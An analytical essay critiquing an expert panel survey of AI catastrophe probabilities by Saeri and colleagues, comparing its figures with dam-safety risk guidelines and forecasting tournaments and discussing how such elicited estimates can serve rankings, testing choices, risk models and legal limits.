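### Is a 10% chance of catastrophe intolerable?

Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", and that such a risk would probably trigger mandatory safeguards. The two sources they cite, the Bureau of Reclamation's guidelines and a paper on the US Army Corps of Engineers' guidelines, are both about dams.

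Dam guidelines use yearly chances. If the chance is the same every year, 10% over five years is equivalent to

1 − (1 − 0.10)^(1/5) = 2.1% a year.

The bureau's guideline becomes stricter as the number of people a failure could kill rises, up to a point:

| Deaths if the dam fails | Guideline for the yearly chance of failure | How far 2.1% exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 210 times |
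| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 2,100 times |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1,000,000 | 21,000 times |

These gaps are enormous, but the guideline is for one dam, while the panel considered AI across the whole world. If 360 dams each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing every year, the chance of at least one failure within five years would be about 16%. That is higher than the 10% that Saeri and colleagues call intolerable, even though every dam would meet the guideline for small death tolls.

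The guideline also covers different harms. It concerns deaths from flooding, whereas the panel's catastrophes include a financial loss of 100 billion dollars with no deaths. The bureau has no numerical limit for incidents that cause damage without a dam failing. If panellists were mostly thinking of financial losses, the guideline is little help in judging whether the risk is tolerable.

The argument is much stronger for mass deaths. Suppose only one in a thousand of the catastrophes the panel had in mind would kill a million people. A 2.1% yearly chance of catastrophe would then mean about 21 expected deaths a year. The diagonal part of the bureau's guideline, which covers failures that could kill between 10 and 1,000 people, allows 0.001 expected deaths a year per dam, or 0.36 for 360 dams. So the panel could have overestimated the probability by a factor of 50 and the risk would still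 exceed the total for all 360 dams. But comparing the panel's estimate with a tolerance limit doesn't test whether the estimate is even roughly right.

Exceeding the guideline doesn't trigger mandatory action at the bureau either, since the team still has to make its case. The bureau also states that it makes no broader claim in its guidelines about what risks society should accept. The Army Corps starts by asking whether society is willing to live with a dam's risk to secure its benefits (USACE, *Interim Approach for Risk-Informed Designs for Dam and Levee Projects*, 2022). Saeri and colleagues didn't ask their panel about benefits, so we can't use their survey to answer that question for AI.

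### Do the survey and the tournament disagree?

Forecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament gave far lower figures than the panel run by Saeri and colleagues, who report that estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 from such tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The panel's highest estimate, 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, is about 60 to 2,000 times as high.

Much of this gap could come from the definitions. A catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people in the tournament, compared with a million in the survey. If each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an event ten times rarer, the stricter definition would reduce 21.5% to about 0.03%, which is within the tournament's range. If it makes an event only three times rarer, the result would be 0.9%, more than twice the tournament's highest figure. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and neither calculation accounts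 for the financial losses and other harms that the survey also counted. The tournament's forecasters also answered three years earlier, about a longer period and with less knowledge of recent AI models.

The two sets of figures therefore don't show that either group was greatly overconfident, or that the groups agree. Asking the survey panel the tournament's exact question would have shown how much they disagree.

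Saeri and colleagues also describe their results as broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". They cite, for example, a Metaculus question on whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion. Agreement within a factor of ten is weak support for a figure like 21%, because a platform estimate of 3% would also count as agreement.

### The missing question about overlap

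Saeri and colleagues warn that readers can't combine the panel's separate figures into an overall chance of catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85% if the risks were independent, but could be higher or lower if they weren't.

The chance of at least one catastrophe can be much lower if the risks share a cause than if they are independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that safeguards fail everywhere. If they fail, each of the 18 risks has a 50% chance of producing a catastrophe, and if they hold, none does. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is only about 20%. Dam engineers face the same problem when they add up the probabilities of the different ways a dam could fail, and the bureau warns that simple addition can count the same failure twice.

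The organisers could have asked each panellist for the chance that at least one of the risks they rated would cause a catastrophe by September 2030. A follow-up question could check the answer: if there is at least one catastrophe, how many of those risks would you expect to have caused one, counting the same disaster under every risk that applies? The answers should fit this equation:

sum of the separate chances = chance of at least one × expected number of risks involved

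For 18 risks at 10% each, the sum is 1.8. A panellist who expects six risks to be involved in a catastrophe should therefore put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 30%, or at 90% if they expect two. Someone who answers 25% and two has contradicted their earlier estimates, since 0.25 × 2 is 0.5, not 1.8. The organisers could point this out before the next round. Readers then wouldn't have to choose between 20% and 85% on their own, though the check can't make the answers accurate.

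### Ranking priorities

A ranking needs less accuracy than most other uses. If a panel overestimates every risk's probability by a factor of two, the order stays the same. A ranking does require that the same people rate all the risks, or that different raters have at least a few risks in common, and that the gaps between scores are larger than the noise. A large Delphi study can meet this standard if its organisers sort the risks into broad bands instead of publishing an exact order.

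The Bureau of Reclamation sorts its dams into five priority levels. It doesn't rely on estimated risk alone, because teams assessing different dams can't be perfectly consistent with one another. AI surveys in which different experts rate different risks have the same problem.

A ranking of risks also doesn't show where money would prevent the most harm. Suppose one risk has an expected harm of 100 units and a new programme could prevent 1% of it, while another has an expected harm of 20 units and the same money could prevent half. The money would prevent 1 unit of harm if spent on the larger risk and 10 if spent on the smaller one. A panel used to allocate a budget would therefore also have to estimate how easy each risk is to reduce.

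### Choosing what to test

Testing is often most useful where experts disagree, even if another risk is larger. For example, a company might be deciding whether to spend $20 million on safeguards. The safeguards would prevent an expected loss of $60 million if its AI model helps attackers, and no loss if it doesn't.

If the panel gives a 50% chance that the model helps attackers, the company should buy the safeguards, because they cost $20 million and the expected loss without them is $30 million. A perfect test would let the company buy them only when they are needed, at an average cost of $10 million, so the test is worth up to $10 million. If the panel had said 95%, the test would be worth only up to $1 million, because the company would almost certainly need the safeguards.

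The bureau's engineers use similar logic. When new information could plausibly move a dam's risk estimate across the guideline, they first try to understand the risk better. When the estimate is high and unlikely to change, they concentrate on reducing the risk.

Small panels that collect private first estimates and written reasons are well suited to choosing what to test, because they show what people disagree about. For example, an experiment could investigate what divided the two groups in Murray and colleagues' malware pilot. Varied stakeholder panels and simulated panels can also suggest things to test. A wrong suggestion usually leads only to an unnecessary test. Wrongly dismissing a danger can do much more damage, so a low average rating alone isn't a good reason to drop a test.

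### Filling a risk model

A risk model needs numbers with units, such as attacks per year or the chance that one step succeeds if the previous one did. A severity rating of 4 can't go into such a model, and neither can a probability of "catastrophe" that covers ten kinds of harm. The most suitable design for getting usable numbers is a small IDEA or SHELF panel of domain experts who also understand AI. The experts give a range for every estimate and answer calibration questions on similar quantities.

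Organisers can also check parts of the model. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing its estimates with the results of uplift studies before adding those results to it. If a panel expects AI to double novices' success rate and a trial finds a rise of 10%, the organisers have evidence about both that step and the panel's accuracy. Without such checks, the numbers may still help organisers explore which safeguards matter most, but they don't provide a reliable total.

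The required standard also depends on the model's purpose. Jackson and colleagues write that estimates of the minimum risk, or of its direction, may be enough to choose between safeguards. Showing that a risk is below a limit requires an estimate of how bad it could plausibly be.

### Triggering a legal limit

A legal limit requires the strongest evidence, because a wrong answer could ban a useful product or allow a disaster. The panel must estimate exactly the event the law defines, and different panels with the same evidence should come out on the same side of the limit. In the malware pilot, the two groups were on opposite sides of 50% on the hardest exercise, so they would have failed this test if the limit had been 50%.

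Regulators also have to decide which number to compare with the limit. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) describe two options for measurements of how much a model helps people do harm, the average or the upper end of the confidence interval. If the interval includes the limit, they recommend collecting a larger sample. They also advise setting limits conservatively to leave a margin of safety.

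Increasing the sample size is good advice for an experiment but can be misleading for a panel. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe, with an interval of 8.9% to 18.1%. If the acceptable limit were 15%, the average would be below it but the upper end of the interval would be above it. With nine times as many similar experts and the same average, the upper end would fall to about 14.6% and the risk would pass, even though nobody had learned anything new about false information.

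A legal trigger also gives panellists and the people who choose them a reason to influence the result. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought an organisation shouldn't audit a developer it also works for. Some wanted developers to produce a basic risk model and independent evaluators to challenge it.

No current panel design provides enough evidence to justify a ban on its own. A regulator could instead use a high score to start an investigation and require the developer to submit test results and a written safety case. If the panel was wrong, the developer would lose some time and money, but the regulator wouldn't have banned a safe product.

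### How quickly the figures age

A five-year forecast starts going out of date as soon as panellists submit it. Saeri and colleagues' forecast period runs from September 2025 to September 2030, so by December 2026 a quarter of it has passed. If the yearly chance is constant and no catastrophe has happened, an original estimate of 10% should fall to 7.6% for the remaining time. If faster AI progress has since doubled the yearly chance, the estimate should instead rise to about 15%. A reader who still quotes 10% is making an assumption about AI progress, probably without realising it.

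Some answers stay current longer than others. An estimate of how many attackers use AI may be out of date within months, and a new law can immediately change who is responsible for a harm. A judgement about how bad it is to lose political freedom will probably last longer.

Legal timetables vary. Companies that sign the EU Code must reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate, for example after a serious incident or a major change in a model's capabilities. The California Legislature requires developers in the state to send the state government a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months or on another schedule. Saeri and colleagues published their results in June 2026, seven months after the last round. A study that takes this long to publish can't keep a quarterly report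 up to date, but a standing panel that answers a few questions each month could.

Important new evidence may appear between scheduled updates, so organisers could publish with the original results a list of events that would make an update necessary. For a panel on cyberattacks, these might include a model that solves every exercise in the benchmark, or the first confirmed attack that an AI system carries out without human help. Readers would then know when to stop relying on the figures, even if the organisers have no money for another round.

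### Data or recorded opinion?

The best argument for treating elicited scores as data is that decision-makers can't avoid judgements about probability. Suppose a company refuses to spend $10 million on a safeguard that would prevent a loss of $1 billion. If it cares only about expected cost, it is acting as if the chance of that loss is below 1%. A panel makes this judgement explicit, so that other people can examine it, compare it with other estimates and sometimes score its accuracy. Pooling experts' estimates has improved accuracy in fields where researchers could check the answers. Dam engineers also show that a public body can base serious decisions partly on subjective probabilities, as long as it documents them and doesn't pretend that they are precise.

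The best argument against using panel ratings as risk data is that a measurement has to depend on the thing it measures. A thermometer is useful because it would show a different number if the room were colder. If the true chance of an AI catastrophe were ten times lower, it isn't clear that today's panels would give different answers. Panellists would probably have read the same papers, seen the same benchmark results and heard the same arguments, and in either case they would have had no catastrophe to learn from.

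Dam risk estimates also have a firmer basis than AI panel ratings. The bureau's specialists estimate simple physical events at a structure they can inspect, and they draw on about 60 past floods and dam failures to estimate deaths. An AI panel that rates a whole catastrophe has no structure to inspect and no past cases to learn from. Critics have still objected that the dam process relies too heavily on "inherently fallible" engineering judgement.

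The objection is convincing for whole catastrophes, but much less so for narrower questions. Experts who estimate how often cloned voices fool bank customers would probably have seen different evidence if the true rate were ten times lower. Organisers can test this by giving a panel new experimental results and checking whether its estimates move in the right direction and by a sensible amount. If the panel's estimates stayed the same after an uplift study found that an AI model gave attackers no help, it would be hard to argue that those estimates measured the risk.
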